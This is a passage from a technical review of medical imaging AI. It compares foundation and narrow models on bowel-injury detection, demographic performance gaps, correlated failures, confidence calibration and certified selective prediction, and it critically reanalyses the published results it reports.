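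Of the 100 patients in the main test set, 42 had a bowel injury and 58 had an injured liver, spleen or kidney but a healthy bowel. The researchers also tested the models on 50 patients with nothing wrong in the abdomen. The table lists the models in order of sensitivity, and the last column is in percentage points.

| Model | AUC (95% interval) | Sensitivity | Specificity, healthy abdomen | Specificity, other organ injured | Fall |
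|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 0.64 (0.55–0.73) | 90.5% | 84.0% | 32.8% | 51 |
| RadDINO | 0.68 (0.57–0.79) | 78.6% | 100% | 50.0% | 50 |
| CNN | 0.64 (0.53–0.74) | 73.8% | 96.0% | 55.2% | 41 |
| Transformer | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 42.9% | 100% | 75.9% | 24 |
| Team Oxygen | 0.64 (0.53–0.75) | 40.5% | 100% | 87.9% | 12 |

Raythatha and colleagues attribute the larger falls for MedCLIP and RadDINO to "organ confusion". They argue that broad pretraining teaches a model to detect abnormalities, but that without enough labelled examples it can't identify the affected organ. They rule out the rarity of bowel injury as the cause because nobody in either comparison group had one.

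That reasoning explains why each model does worse when another organ is injured, but it doesn't establish that foundation models are more prone to the problem, because the models ran at very different operating points. In the table, the higher a model's sensitivity, the more its performance fell. A lower threshold produces more false alarms, and these will appear first among patients whose scans look abnormal. The CNN's sensitivity was closest to RadDINO's, and its performance fell almost as much.

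The AUC is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the threshold. In the main test set, every patient without a bowel injury had another injured organ, so the AUC measures how well a model distinguishes patients with a bowel injury from those with only other organ injuries. If the foundation models confused organs more often, their AUCs should be lower. They are 0.64 and 0.68, compared with 0.58 to 0.64 for the task-specific models, and the intervals overlap widely.

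RadDINO flagged 78.6% of patients with a bowel injury and 50% of those with only other injuries, a difference of about 29 points. The difference was also about 29 points for the CNN, 28 for Team Oxygen, 23 for MedCLIP and 19 for the transformer. RadDINO and Team Oxygen seem to separate the two groups about equally well but use different thresholds for flagging a patient. Setting all five models to the same sensitivity would test this directly.

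The researchers also took the patients with healthy abdomens from the training data. The four trained models, unlike MedCLIP, may have learned from these scans, which would raise their specificity and exaggerate the fall. Both foundation models had learned mostly from chest images, so a model trained on many abdominal scans might do better.

The study is better evidence of a weakness that all five models share. Eight winning entries in the original competition had an average AUC of 0.85 for bowel injury, but the organisers didn't report results separately for patients with other injuries. The same model would score much higher on a test set with many healthy abdomens than on these 100 patients.

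A large fall in specificity can make false alarms easier to predict. RadDINO's classifier raised no false alarms in the 50 patients with healthy abdomens, but 29 in the 58 with another injury. A doctor who sees a torn liver on the scan therefore knows to distrust a flag for bowel injury. But a patient with a torn liver also needs careful bowel checks, so the tool is least useful for the patients doctors most want help with.

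### Age, sex and race

Gaps between groups of patients were well known in narrow models before foundation models existed. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* describes how chest X-ray classifiers underdiagnose women, Black patients and people with poor access to care, especially those in more than one of these groups. The underdiagnosis gap is the difference between two groups in the share of sick patients the model classifies as healthy. If a model misses 10% of sick men and 18% of sick women, the gap is eight percentage points.

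In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured these gaps in CheXzero, which learned from chest X-rays and their reports. On 666 films, CheXzero matched or beat radiologists at several diagnoses, but its gaps between patient groups were larger than theirs. On Spanish films, the gap between men and women was more than five points for 31 of 48 findings, and the gap between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40 was more than 20 points for 45. The most extreme figures may depend on very few patients. For example, the age gap was 100 points for breathing tubes inserted through the neck, but only 163 films showed one.

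Yang and colleagues also compared CheXzero with a conventional DenseNet that was about as accurate overall. CheXzero's gaps were consistently smaller on films from MIMIC, the Boston collection it was trained on, but the DenseNet's were generally smaller on four outside collections. Using the Boston results to choose the fairer model for the other hospitals would therefore usually have led to the wrong choice.

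*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* found larger gaps between patient groups in a foundation model than in a narrow DenseNet, even without changing hospitals. The study set each model's threshold so that 20% of healthy patients overall received a false alarm, then measured sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate in each group. For fluid around the lung, classifiers built on the foundation model scored 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients than for the average group. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of breadth, because all of the DenseNet's layers were trained on films from the test hospital, while the foundation model's encoder was frozen.

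Other results are mixed. *Advancing human-centric AI for robust X-ray analysis through holistic self-supervised learning* tested models on one sex after training them on the other. RayDINO, a foundation model pretrained without labels, was more affected by the change than two models pretrained with labels, but it was also more accurate. A model can therefore have a larger gap between the sexes and still serve both better. *From Embeddings to Accuracy* tested classifiers built on another foundation model, MedImageInsight, and found only small differences between men and women (at most 1.8%) and no significant differences by age.

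Performance gaps by age appear more often than gaps by sex or race. Sourget and colleagues saw them across their six chest X-ray models. *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models* compared two models, one pretrained on 904,170 retinal photographs from London and the other on the same number from Shanghai. Age affected fairness in both, while sex and ethnicity had little effect. In *Benchmarking Vision Encoders for Image Classification in Ophthalmology*, gaps by age and sex were nearly the same whichever encoder the researchers used. If that holds elsewhere, a hospital could learn something about one model's gaps from another's.

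### Where the gaps come from

A common explanation is that models recognise a patient's race or sex from the image and use it as a shortcut. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested this on 230,697 films from one Boston hospital. They estimated how much of a model's features a simple linear formula could predict from a characteristic such as sex, subtracted that part, and retrained the classifier for each finding. They then calculated

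dependence = AUC before the subtraction − AUC after it

A dependence of zero means the classifier does just as well without that information. A classifier could identify sex from the original features with an AUC of 0.942, but the dependence on sex was less than 0.001. For race, the AUC was 0.83 and the dependence was 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to identify, with an AUC of 0.774, but the dependence on it was higher, at 0.018. This makes medical sense because heart failure often enlarges the heart and puts fluid in the lungs, which are among the findings the classifiers were meant to detect.

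The average gap in AUC between racial groups was 0.069, far larger than the 0.0015. Kim and colleagues found that the gap followed differences in how common each finding was in each group, so removing race from the features would do little to close it. The gap also had no simple relationship to a model's breadth. DINOv2, a general image encoder, had the smallest racial gap, at 0.056, while a DenseNet trained only on labelled chest X-rays had one of the largest, at 0.083. The method for removing race and sex from the features removes only what a linear formula can capture. A more flexible network could still recognise both afterwards, so a more complicated shortcut remains possible.

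The strength of the association between a characteristic and a finding in the patient records, measured by the odds ratio, explained about half of the variation in dependence. If 40% of patients with heart failure have fluid around the lung and 10% of other patients do, the odds are 0.67 and 0.11, and the odds ratio is 6. A hospital can calculate this before it runs any model and check the characteristics with the strongest associations first, which could help it forecast problems. Nobody has yet confirmed at a second hospital that the odds ratio is related to dependence.

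General-purpose chatbots can also introduce bias when the user states the patient's race or sex in words. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) gave 286 published cases to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, changing only the stated race and sex. They conclude that the models showed racial and sex biases. However, only 10 of their 216 comparisons between races and 4 of their 72 between sexes were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 11 and 4. The data are therefore compatible with no bias in these 2025 models.

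Examples in the prompt may have a stronger effect. *BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025) studied how vision-language models diagnose skin cancer and pneumothorax after being shown a few solved cases. The models picked up from those cases how common the disease was in each demographic group, and the choice of cases also changed how well they performed for different groups. A developer can measure a narrow detector's performance gaps between groups once for each version, but a chatbot's gaps can change whenever a user changes the examples. *Hearsay* (2026) found that vision-language models' diagnoses vary with the patient's stated demographics even without an image.

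### Do products built on one foundation model fail together?

A hospital might buy a second detector to catch the first one's mistakes. If each misses 10% of cases, the share that both miss is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

where p is 0.1 and r is the correlation between their misses. With no correlation, both miss 1% of cases. With a correlation of 0.5 they both miss 5.5%, and with a correlation of 1 the second detector adds nothing. Two products built on the same foundation model could have a high correlation, even if different companies sell them.

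In *Different Models, Shared Failures*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured whether programs that outline bowel polyps, brain tumours, a chamber of the heart, and two structures at the back of the eye fail on the same images. They froze public encoders and trained several small output layers on each. Programs with the same encoder did well and badly on almost the same images. The average correlations between their Dice scores were 0.96 to 0.99, compared with 0.40 to 0.75 for different encoders from the same family and 0.19 to 0.65 for encoders from different families.

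Such small output layers leave little room for programs with the same encoder to differ, so the first result is not surprising. The correlations between different encoders matter more to a hospital looking for an independent second opinion. Choi and colleagues convert correlated failures into an effective number of models:

effective number = M / (1 + (M − 1) × r)

Here M is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their failures, with a failure defined as a score in roughly the worst third. Four models with a correlation of 0.5 count as 4/2.5, or 1.6 independent models. In the experiments, four different encoders counted as 1.56 independent models for polyps and 2.92 for the optic disc, the task on which their failures were least correlated.

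Companies usually train more than a small output layer, which can make products built on different foundation models more alike. Fine-tuning the encoders to outline the optic cup, a hollow within the optic disc, raised the average correlation between different encoders from 0.31 to as much as 0.66. The effective number for four encoders fell from 2.42 to between 1.65 and 1.75, but hardly changed when the task was outlining polyps.

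Narrow models also fail on the same cases. Choi and colleagues used nnU-Net, a standard method for training models to outline structures in images, to train five models on different selections from the same optic-cup data. Their errors overlapped so much that the five counted as only 1.26 independent models. Shared training data may therefore matter as much as a shared encoder. Outside medicine, *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) similarly found that sharing training data reliably led systems to fail the same individuals, while the effect of sharing a foundation model depended on how developers adapted it.

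Buying from different companies may not solve the problem for chatbots either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models' answers agreed with each other more than with the truth. The correlation was stronger among models from the same company and among larger models. Neither study tested the detectors hospitals buy, since this one used language models and Choi and colleagues used public encoders for outlining tasks.

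A hospital could measure the correlation by running two products on the same few hundred labelled scans and counting the cases both get wrong. It would be harder to tell whether a nodule detector and a pneumothorax detector miss findings in the same patients, because few patients have both conditions. Their false alarms would be easier to compare, since most patients have neither.

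## Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A model's confidence may reveal its errors even if nobody can say which patients it fails on. If a detector gives its correct flags a score of 0.95 and its false alarms 0.55, a radiologist knows which flags to doubt. Researchers usually begin by checking whether a model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. When a calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right.

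### Measuring the gap

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, often 10 or 15 of them, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = sum over all bins of (n / N) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here n is the number of answers in the bin and N is the total number. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 75 are right, and 100 answers at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gap is 0.15 in the first bin and zero in the second. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.075.

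A model can have an ECE of zero even if its confidence scores don't help anyone find its errors. Model B, whose 50 errors in 1,000 scans follow no visible pattern, would have an ECE of zero if it gave every scan a confidence of 95%, but its errors would have the same score as its correct readings.

An overconfident model can still make errors that are easy to find. Suppose a model gives 99% confidence to each of its 900 right answers and 95% to each of its 100 wrong ones. Its average confidence is 98.6%, but its accuracy is only 90%. A hospital that had a radiologist check every answer below 97% confidence would catch all the errors.

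How well confidence sorts right answers from wrong ones must therefore be measured separately. One option is the AUC, which here is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Model B would score 0.5 and the overconfident model 1. The Brier score reflects both calibration and sorting.

A low ECE is especially easy to get for a rare finding. If 2% of films show a pneumothorax, a program that gives every film a score of 0.02 has an ECE of zero for that finding.

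### Correcting confidence with a temperature

Developers can adjust a model's confidence after training, and the most common method is temperature scaling. Before a network produces probabilities, it calculates a raw number, called a logit, for each possible answer. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling divides every logit z by the same number T first:

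probability of answer i = e^(z_i / T) / (sum of e^(z_j / T) over all answers j)

To choose T, developers run the model on labelled cases kept out of training and pick the value that makes the correct labels most probable overall. They then use the same T for every future case. A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and a T below 1 raises it.

In the example with 200 answers, logits of 2.2 and 0 give a confidence of 90%. With T = 2 they become 1.1 and 0, and the confidence falls to 75%, which matches that group's accuracy. But the same T also lowers the confidence of the 60% group to 55%, although its accuracy was 60%. The ECE falls from 0.075 to 0.025 rather than zero, because a single T can't correct two groups that need different adjustments.

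Temperature scaling never changes which answer the model ranks highest. In a yes-or-no task, it also keeps the cases in the same order of confidence, so it can't improve how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

T depends on how overconfident the model was on the cases used to choose it. Huang and Razavian (2026), in *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models*, warn that the method can fail when those cases don't represent later ones. Suppose that at a new hospital, only 60% of the answers with an original confidence of 90% are right. The correction still turns 90% into 75%, which is 15 points too high.

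A change in the mix of patients can also make stated confidence inaccurate, even if the images don't change. A confidence of 75% in each flag would have been accurate in BriefCase's test, but would be far too high at a hospital where pneumothorax is rare.

The correction can also make stated confidence less accurate at a new hospital. Suppose a cautious network gives 70% confidence to answers that are right 85% of the time. Setting T to about 0.5 raises that confidence to 85%. If accuracy on such answers drops to 70% at the new hospital, the corrected confidence is 15 points too high, while the original would have been right.

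### Newer and older networks

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found this pattern in real networks. They compared three newer designs (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet, Swin and the Vision Transformer, or ViT) on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The newer networks were more accurate but underconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time, with an ECE of 0.094, while the ViT was right 81.8% of the time, with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the ViT.

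The researchers then tested the networks on ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs that others had collected in the same way as the originals. Without any correction, the newer networks' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older networks' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Hekler and colleagues explain that a shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, which partly cancels the original error in a network that starts out too cautious. The improvement therefore does not show that the newer networks can recognise unfamiliar pictures, and the two errors will not necessarily be the same size.

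Corrections fitted on the original photographs improved calibration under mild blurring, noise and similar damage, but worsened it when the damage was severe. At the two highest of five severity levels, temperature scaling raised EVA's expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.018 and 0.034. Corrections also worsened ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs. The older ResNet and ViT still improved on that set, though less than on ImageNet-V2.

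Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet on four medical datasets: 780 breast ultrasound images, 5,586 chest X-rays of children, 10,015 photographs of skin lesions and 109,309 retinal scans. On all four, the convolutional networks (ResNet and ConvNeXt), which build up their analysis from small neighbouring areas of the image, were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers (ViT and BEiT). Whether the design was old or new made no difference.

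The newer networks were also less robust to shift than they had been on ImageNet. When the researchers damaged the skin photographs, ECE rose along with the error rate for every design. Hekler and colleagues suggest that the robustness on ImageNet came from pretraining on vast numbers of similar photographs, and that fewer such images are available for medical tasks.

The study compares network designs and training methods, not narrow and generalist products. After fine-tuning, every network in the medical tests was narrow. But the results suggest that a hospital can't infer a product's calibration from its accuracy or the age of its design.

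### Foundation models and conventional networks on the same images

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) compared the calibration of classifiers trained from random parameters with that of classifiers built on foundation models. The medical tasks involved real shifts in the data: new mammography scanners, different hospitals for chest X-rays, different cameras and countries for retinal photographs, and different staining of tissue slides. The classifiers built on foundation models were better calibrated on both familiar and shifted data, whichever correction the researchers applied. A further test indicated that the improvement came from pretraining, not network size.

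A model that starts from random parameters is a weak comparison, though, because developers of narrow models usually begin with a network trained on ordinary photographs. In *Is a CNN–Transformer Ensemble Worth It*, Seelaboyina and Khan (2026) made a fairer comparison by fine-tuning EVA-X-S, a foundation model pretrained on chest X-rays, and DenseNet121, pretrained on photographs, to detect the same 14 findings. They trained each model with two recipes and tested both models on 25,596 films.

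| ECE | Standard training | Extra weight on rare findings |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-X-S | 0.012 | 0.378 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.014 | 0.390 |

The training recipe mattered far more than the model. The second recipe gives positive films more weight to offset their rarity. If 2% of films show a finding, each positive film counts 49 times as much as a negative one, so the two groups carry equal weight in training. A film with a 2% chance of showing the finding then gets a score of about 0.5. The scores may still rank the films well, but they no longer give the probability of the finding.

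This kind of error is easy to correct on familiar data. For an ensemble of five conventional networks trained with the second recipe, adjusting each model's scores for each finding reduced the ECE from 0.397 to 0.013. A model such as Pillar-0 could need a separate adjustment for every finding, including those with very few positive scans to fit it on. This study used films from a single collection, so it doesn't show whether either model would stay calibrated at another hospital.

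Poyrazer, Yağcı and Erten (2026), in *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?*, tested a change of hospital. They trained small classifiers on three frozen encoders to detect diabetic eye disease serious enough for specialist referral. MedSigLIP was trained on many kinds of medical image, RETFound on retinal images, and EfficientNet-B0 on ordinary photographs. The classifiers' training images came from India and the external test images from France. The table gives results after temperature scaling, with T chosen on the Indian images.

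| Encoder | AUC, India and France | ECE, India and France | Brier score, France |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedSigLIP | 0.985, 0.915 | 0.014, 0.109 | 0.127 |
| RETFound | 0.984, 0.697 | 0.018, 0.086 | 0.185 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.981, 0.745 | 0.022, 0.149 | 0.182 |

MedSigLIP, EfficientNet-B0 and RETFound were all well calibrated in India and overconfident in France. Temperature scaling barely helped in France. It lowered the expected calibration error by 0.004 for MedSigLIP and 0.014 for EfficientNet-B0, and raised it by 0.002 for RETFound.

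RETFound had the lowest ECE in France even though it was the worst at recognising the disease. Poyrazer and colleagues explain that its probabilities were bunched near the decision threshold, which can produce a low ECE without useful predictions. The Brier scores are more informative. In France, 26.2% of the images showed disease that needed referral, so giving every image a probability of 26.2% would result in a Brier score of 0.193. RETFound and EfficientNet-B0 barely beat that, while MedSigLIP did much better.

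MedSigLIP, the broadest medical encoder, therefore handled the move best, but it also received images with four times as many pixels. Fine-tuning might also change the ranking. Poyrazer and colleagues note that RETFound has reached an AUC of 0.822 on the French images after fine-tuning, compared with 0.697 in their study.

Medical pretraining usually improves calibration. Huang and Razavian trained linear classifiers on frozen encoders of the same design and size for nine datasets, and measured expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On one set of chest X-rays, RadDINO, which was pretrained on chest X-rays, had an ECE of 0.015, compared with 0.073 for DINOv2, which was pretrained on general images. But when the task was to distinguish 32 cancer types on tissue slides, DINOv2 had an ECE of 0.015 and UNI, a pathology model, had 0.070. On a set of retinal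 photographs, one version of RETFound, a retinal model, had the lowest ECE of five encoders but the worst Brier score, which also depends on how well a model separates the classes.

Average figures can also hide poor calibration on the cases that matter most. *SCALE* (2026) reports that calibration error in eight pathology foundation models was concentrated in diagnostically difficult cases. If most of a hospital's slides are easy, the model's overall expected calibration error might still look reassuringly low.

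Choosing a calibration method in advance is also difficult. Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026), in *MVC-Bench*, compared seven methods on vision-language models that classify retinal photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays. For each model, they ranked the methods by ECE on familiar data and again on data from elsewhere. Across 30 comparisons, the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.06, on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). The method that worked best on familiar data was therefore no more likely than any other to work best on data from elsewhere.

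Roschewitz and colleagues found that adding unrelated pictures of textures to the cases used to fit the correction often improved calibration under shift. This probably works by making the model less confident in general, since no medical label is right for a picture of a texture. That would also explain why it sometimes made calibration worse on familiar data. A developer may therefore have to choose between good calibration at the original hospital and at a new one.

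These studies measure calibration directly, but only in models that choose from a fixed list of answers. They give no reason to think that building a product on a foundation model makes its confidence less trustworthy. When generalist models answer in free text, however, it is often unclear what their confidence refers to.

### Fixed scores and confidence in words

A pneumothorax detector's score refers only to whether a film shows a pneumothorax. A model that writes text can produce at least three different numbers that people call its confidence.

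The first measure of confidence is the probability the model gives to its words. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculate a probability for each possible next token. Suppose a model would describe an X-ray as "pneumothorax" with a probability of 40%, "collapsed lung" with 30% and "air around the lung" with 20%. If all three phrases mean the same thing here, the model gives the diagnosis a probability of 90%, although its most likely wording has only 40%.

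The second measure of confidence is agreement between repeated answers. A tester asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates the share in the largest group. If 18 of 20 answers report a pneumothorax, the confidence is 90%.

The third is the number a model writes when the user asks how sure it is. The model generates this number the same way it generates the rest of its text, and the number need not match either of the other two. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared token probabilities with written confidence for the same answers to text-only exam questions. Token probabilities had the better Brier score for every model, though the gap was small for GPT-4o (0.09 for token probabilities and 0.10 for written confidence).

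An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02 for a detector can't be compared directly with one of 0.30 for a chatbot, because the two figures may be based on different questions, kinds of confidence and definitions of a right answer. A fair comparison would put the same yes-or-no question to both models about the same films, use the same labelled cases to adjust both sets of confidence values, and then test both models on films from another hospital.

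In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, Haupt, Weiß and colleagues (2026) tested a narrow network and three general-purpose models from 2024 on wrist X-rays of the same 1,000 children, half of whom had a fracture. The narrow network, which had trained on X-rays of other children from the same collection, was 82% accurate, and its scores broadly matched the observed fracture rates. The general-purpose models were between 50% and 55% accurate, about as good as guessing.

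The researchers also asked the general-purpose models for a confidence between 0 and 100 on each image. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 90 for 99.4% of the images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average confidence was 79.0 when it was right and 79.2 when it was wrong. GPT-4o's average was higher when it was wrong (65.4) than when it was right (56.1). GPT-4o mostly gave high numbers with "yes" and low numbers with "no", as if the number were the probability of a fracture instead of the probability that its answer was right.

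This is strong evidence that those three models' stated confidence was useless for this task, and that a narrow network trained for the task did better. But the general-purpose models weren't trained for it and are two years old. Their low accuracy doesn't excuse the confidence figures, since a model that was guessing could still have been calibrated by giving its confidence as 50 every time.

Later models show the same overconfidence, at least the openly released ones. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested eight general-purpose models on questions about medical images, measuring confidence by agreement across 20 answers. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 19 to 34 percentage points. Larger models were no better calibrated. The smallest Qwen3-VL model was 56.2% accurate with an average confidence of 86.0%, and the largest was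 65.1% accurate with 95.4% confidence.

Byun and colleagues corrected most of this miscalibration on familiar questions with Platt scaling, which is similar to temperature scaling but adjusts two numbers instead of one. For medium-sized models answering open-ended questions, it reduced the ECE of their written confidence from 0.419 to 0.042. The AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones didn't change. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it stayed at 0.710 on open-ended questions and 0.600 on questions with a fixed set of answers. After the correction, a user could trust the percentages on average but would still often see a wrong answer given higher confidence than a right one.

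Medical training doesn't reliably fix this either. *Confident but Unreliable* (2026) compares six vision-language models on brain MRI, including MedGemma-4B and Gemma-3-4B, the general model it is based on. Medical training improved tumour detection but did not lower the model's confidence when it was wrong. The most accurate of the six, Gemma-4-12B, was also the most confident in its errors. In *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a medically trained version of LLaVA had an average ECE of 0.44 on questions about medical images, compared with 0.28 for Molmo, a general-purpose model. The two models also differ in other ways, which may explain the gap.

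Training models to express confidence accurately works better. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B to state more accurate confidence in words. This cut calibration error by at least 60% without reducing accuracy. It also made the models better at separating right answers from wrong ones, an improvement Platt scaling can't produce.

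Another approach is to have the model give a probability for each possible answer, instead of a written response, when the question has a limited set of answers. In *OmniMed-Jev*, Tang and Chen (2026) trained two versions of one medical model on the same images, which ranged from chest X-rays to blood smears. One version wrote its answers, while the other received a list of possible answers and returned a probability for each. The second version's calibration error was up to ten times lower, and its accuracy was similar on most tasks, though it was worse at counting cells.

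The two versions were equally broad, so this is some of the best evidence that poor calibration in generalist models comes partly from the form of their answers and not from the number of tasks they handle. It isn't conclusive, because the second version also had an extra trained component and learned from more detailed labels, and each type of task had at most 200 test cases.

A list of possible answers doesn't help with a full radiology report, and calibration also means something different there. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes ConRad, a method for training a model to state its confidence alongside its report. In the paper, the model is calibrated if reports with a confidence of 0.7 have an average quality score of 0.7, where the score might measure similarity to a radiologist's report. A confidence of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean a 70%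 chance that the report is free of errors, since a report could score well overall and still miss a pneumothorax.

ConRad can also attach a confidence level to each sentence, which helps a radiologist see which statements to check first. However, if the report leaves out a nodule, there is no sentence about it to mark as low-confidence.

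## Handing uncertain or unsuitable cases to a person

A hospital can set a confidence threshold, accept a model's answers above it and pass the other cases to a radiologist. Researchers call this selective prediction. The two measures that matter are coverage, which is the share of cases the model answers, and the error rate among the answers the hospital accepts.

| Confidence threshold | Accepted answers | Wrong answers accepted | Coverage | Error among accepted answers |
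|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 10% |
| 0.80 | 700 | 35 | 70% | 5% |
| 0.95 | 400 | 8 | 40% | 2% |

Raising the confidence threshold means the model handles fewer scans, but it lowers the error rate on those scans only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence. It would not help a model that gave every scan the same confidence.

### Certifying a threshold

The 5% in the table describes scans the model has already read. When someone picks a threshold because it did well on past scans, part of that result is luck, so the error rate on new scans will often be higher. Learn-then-Test is a four-step statistical method that accounts for this.

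1. The hospital runs the model on its own labelled cases and records the confidence of each answer and whether it was right.
2. It lists candidate thresholds, often 100 of them, spread evenly through the recorded confidence values.
3. For each candidate, it counts the accepted answers and the errors among them, then calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. The bound is higher than the observed rate, and the gap is widest when there are few accepted answers.
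4. It keeps the lowest threshold whose upper bound is within the error rate it will tolerate. If no candidate passes, it certifies nothing, and a person reads every case.

If the true error rate were 20%, ten accepted answers would all be right about 11% of the time, so ten right answers are only weak evidence of a lower error rate. Trying 100 thresholds makes a lucky result much more likely. To keep the total risk of certifying a bad threshold at 5%, the method limits the risk for each candidate to a hundredth of that, or 0.05%.

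This makes strict tolerances expensive. In the version that Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, apply to single models, n accepted answers without a single error are enough to certify a threshold when

(1 − tolerance)^n ≤ 0.0005 / 2.718

That takes 39 answers at a tolerance of 20%, 82 at 10%, 168 at 5% and 856 at 1%. Each wrong answer among them raises the number of answers needed.

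The certificate covers the average error rate on future cases drawn from the same mix as the labelled ones. It does not guarantee accuracy on any particular scan or kind of question. Suppose a generalist model gets 15% of 900 easy questions and 65% of 100 hard ones wrong. Its average error rate is 20%, so it could meet a 20% tolerance while getting most of the hard questions wrong.

### Five general-purpose models

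Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured how many answers a hospital could accept under such a certificate, which tests predictability as well as accuracy. They used five general-purpose vision-language models that anyone can download and run, and no narrow or medical-pretrained ones. The questions came from three public collections. Average accuracy was 60.9% on SLAKE (CT, MRI and X-ray), 47.2% on GMAI-MMBench (multiple-choice questions across many specialties) and 39.5% on PATH-VQA (tissue slides).

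The researchers tried nine confidence measures. Two used the probabilities the model assigned to its words, and three used its replies to further questions, such as whether its answer was correct. The other four were probes, small networks that estimate from the model's internal state whether the answer is right. The probes were trained on questions about everyday photographs.

With one threshold for all five models together and a tolerance of 20%, the best certificate covered 11.5% of answers on SLAKE, 7.1% on GMAI-MMBench and none on PATH-VQA. At a tolerance of 5%, the researchers could not certify any answers, either for a single model or for all five together.

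A shared threshold has to allow for the weakest of the five models, but a hospital would normally install only one. When certified separately, the three most accurate models had much higher coverage on SLAKE at the 20% tolerance (47.8%, 50.7% and 54.6%). At that tolerance, up to one in five accepted answers could still be wrong, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues present their tolerances as illustrations, not clinical standards. At a 10% tolerance, the best coverage for a single model was 26.9%.

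Neither AUC nor calibration error predicted how many answers a confidence measure would certify. On GMAI-MMBench, two confidence measures separated right from wrong answers almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.627 and 0.625, but one certified 2.1% of answers and the other 7.1%. On SLAKE, the measure with the lowest expected calibration error certified fewer answers than the two based on word probabilities. Certification depends on how many errors there are among the most confident answers, while AUC and calibration error average over all answers.

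### What 1,000 labels buy

A hospital can use all its labelled cases to certify a threshold, or it can use half to retrain the confidence probe on medical questions and the other half to certify. The table compares these options for one probe, BICR, with 1,000 labelled SLAKE questions and a tolerance of 20%. Neither option changes the answering models.

| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Certified coverage, threshold only | Certified coverage, retrained probe |
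|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 72.3% | 30.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.4% | 54.1% | 64.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 64.6% | 38.2% | 52.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 51.8% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 47.5% | 0% | 0% |

With one threshold for all five models, retraining the probe raised BICR's certified coverage from 6.8% to 37.6%. With fewer labels, retraining can reduce coverage. With 500 labeled questions, Qwen3-VL-8B's certified coverage was 48.7% with the original probe but 5.1% with the retrained one, because retraining left only 250 questions for certification. Tissue slides needed more labels. On PATH-VQA, a retrained probe with 2,500 labeled questions certified 11.4% of the five models' answers.

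Choosing a threshold without the certificate is risky. When the researchers chose thresholds only by checking that the observed error on the labelled questions was at most 20%, the error on new questions exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 cases, compared with 1 of 210 for certified thresholds. A hospital with no labels might accept any answer with a confidence of at least 0.8. Across the models, collections and two probes, that rule exceeded the 20% error limit in 12 of the 28 combinations where it accepted any answers. In the worst combination, 72.3% of the accepted answers were wrong.

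Even the certified figures may be optimistic for a hospital that sees new patients every day. SLAKE has about 12 questions per image, and the researchers split it by question, so the same images appeared in both halves. When they treated images instead of questions as the independent units, they could no longer certify the 11.5%, but they could still certify 30.6% with the retrained BICR probe.

The results also depend on the grading, which was done by a language model. On a sample of free-form answers, it agreed with a human annotator 96.5% of the time. In most disagreements, the model rejected an answer that the person accepted, so the true coverage may be somewhat higher. At a tolerance of 5%, wrongly rejecting even 3% of answers uses up more than half of that tolerance.

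### Narrow models and rare diseases

Researchers have set up similar schemes for narrow models. Massachusetts General Hospital adjusted a detector of bleeding in the brain to local CT scans. AuntMinnie's *Locally derived calibration sets prove useful for predicting AI performance* reports that the detector abstained on only 7% of cases, with a guarantee that at least 85% of its positive results and 95% of its negative ones were right. Its coverage was therefore 93%, compared with 55% for the general-purpose models, but the tasks and the guarantees differ too much for a fair comparison.

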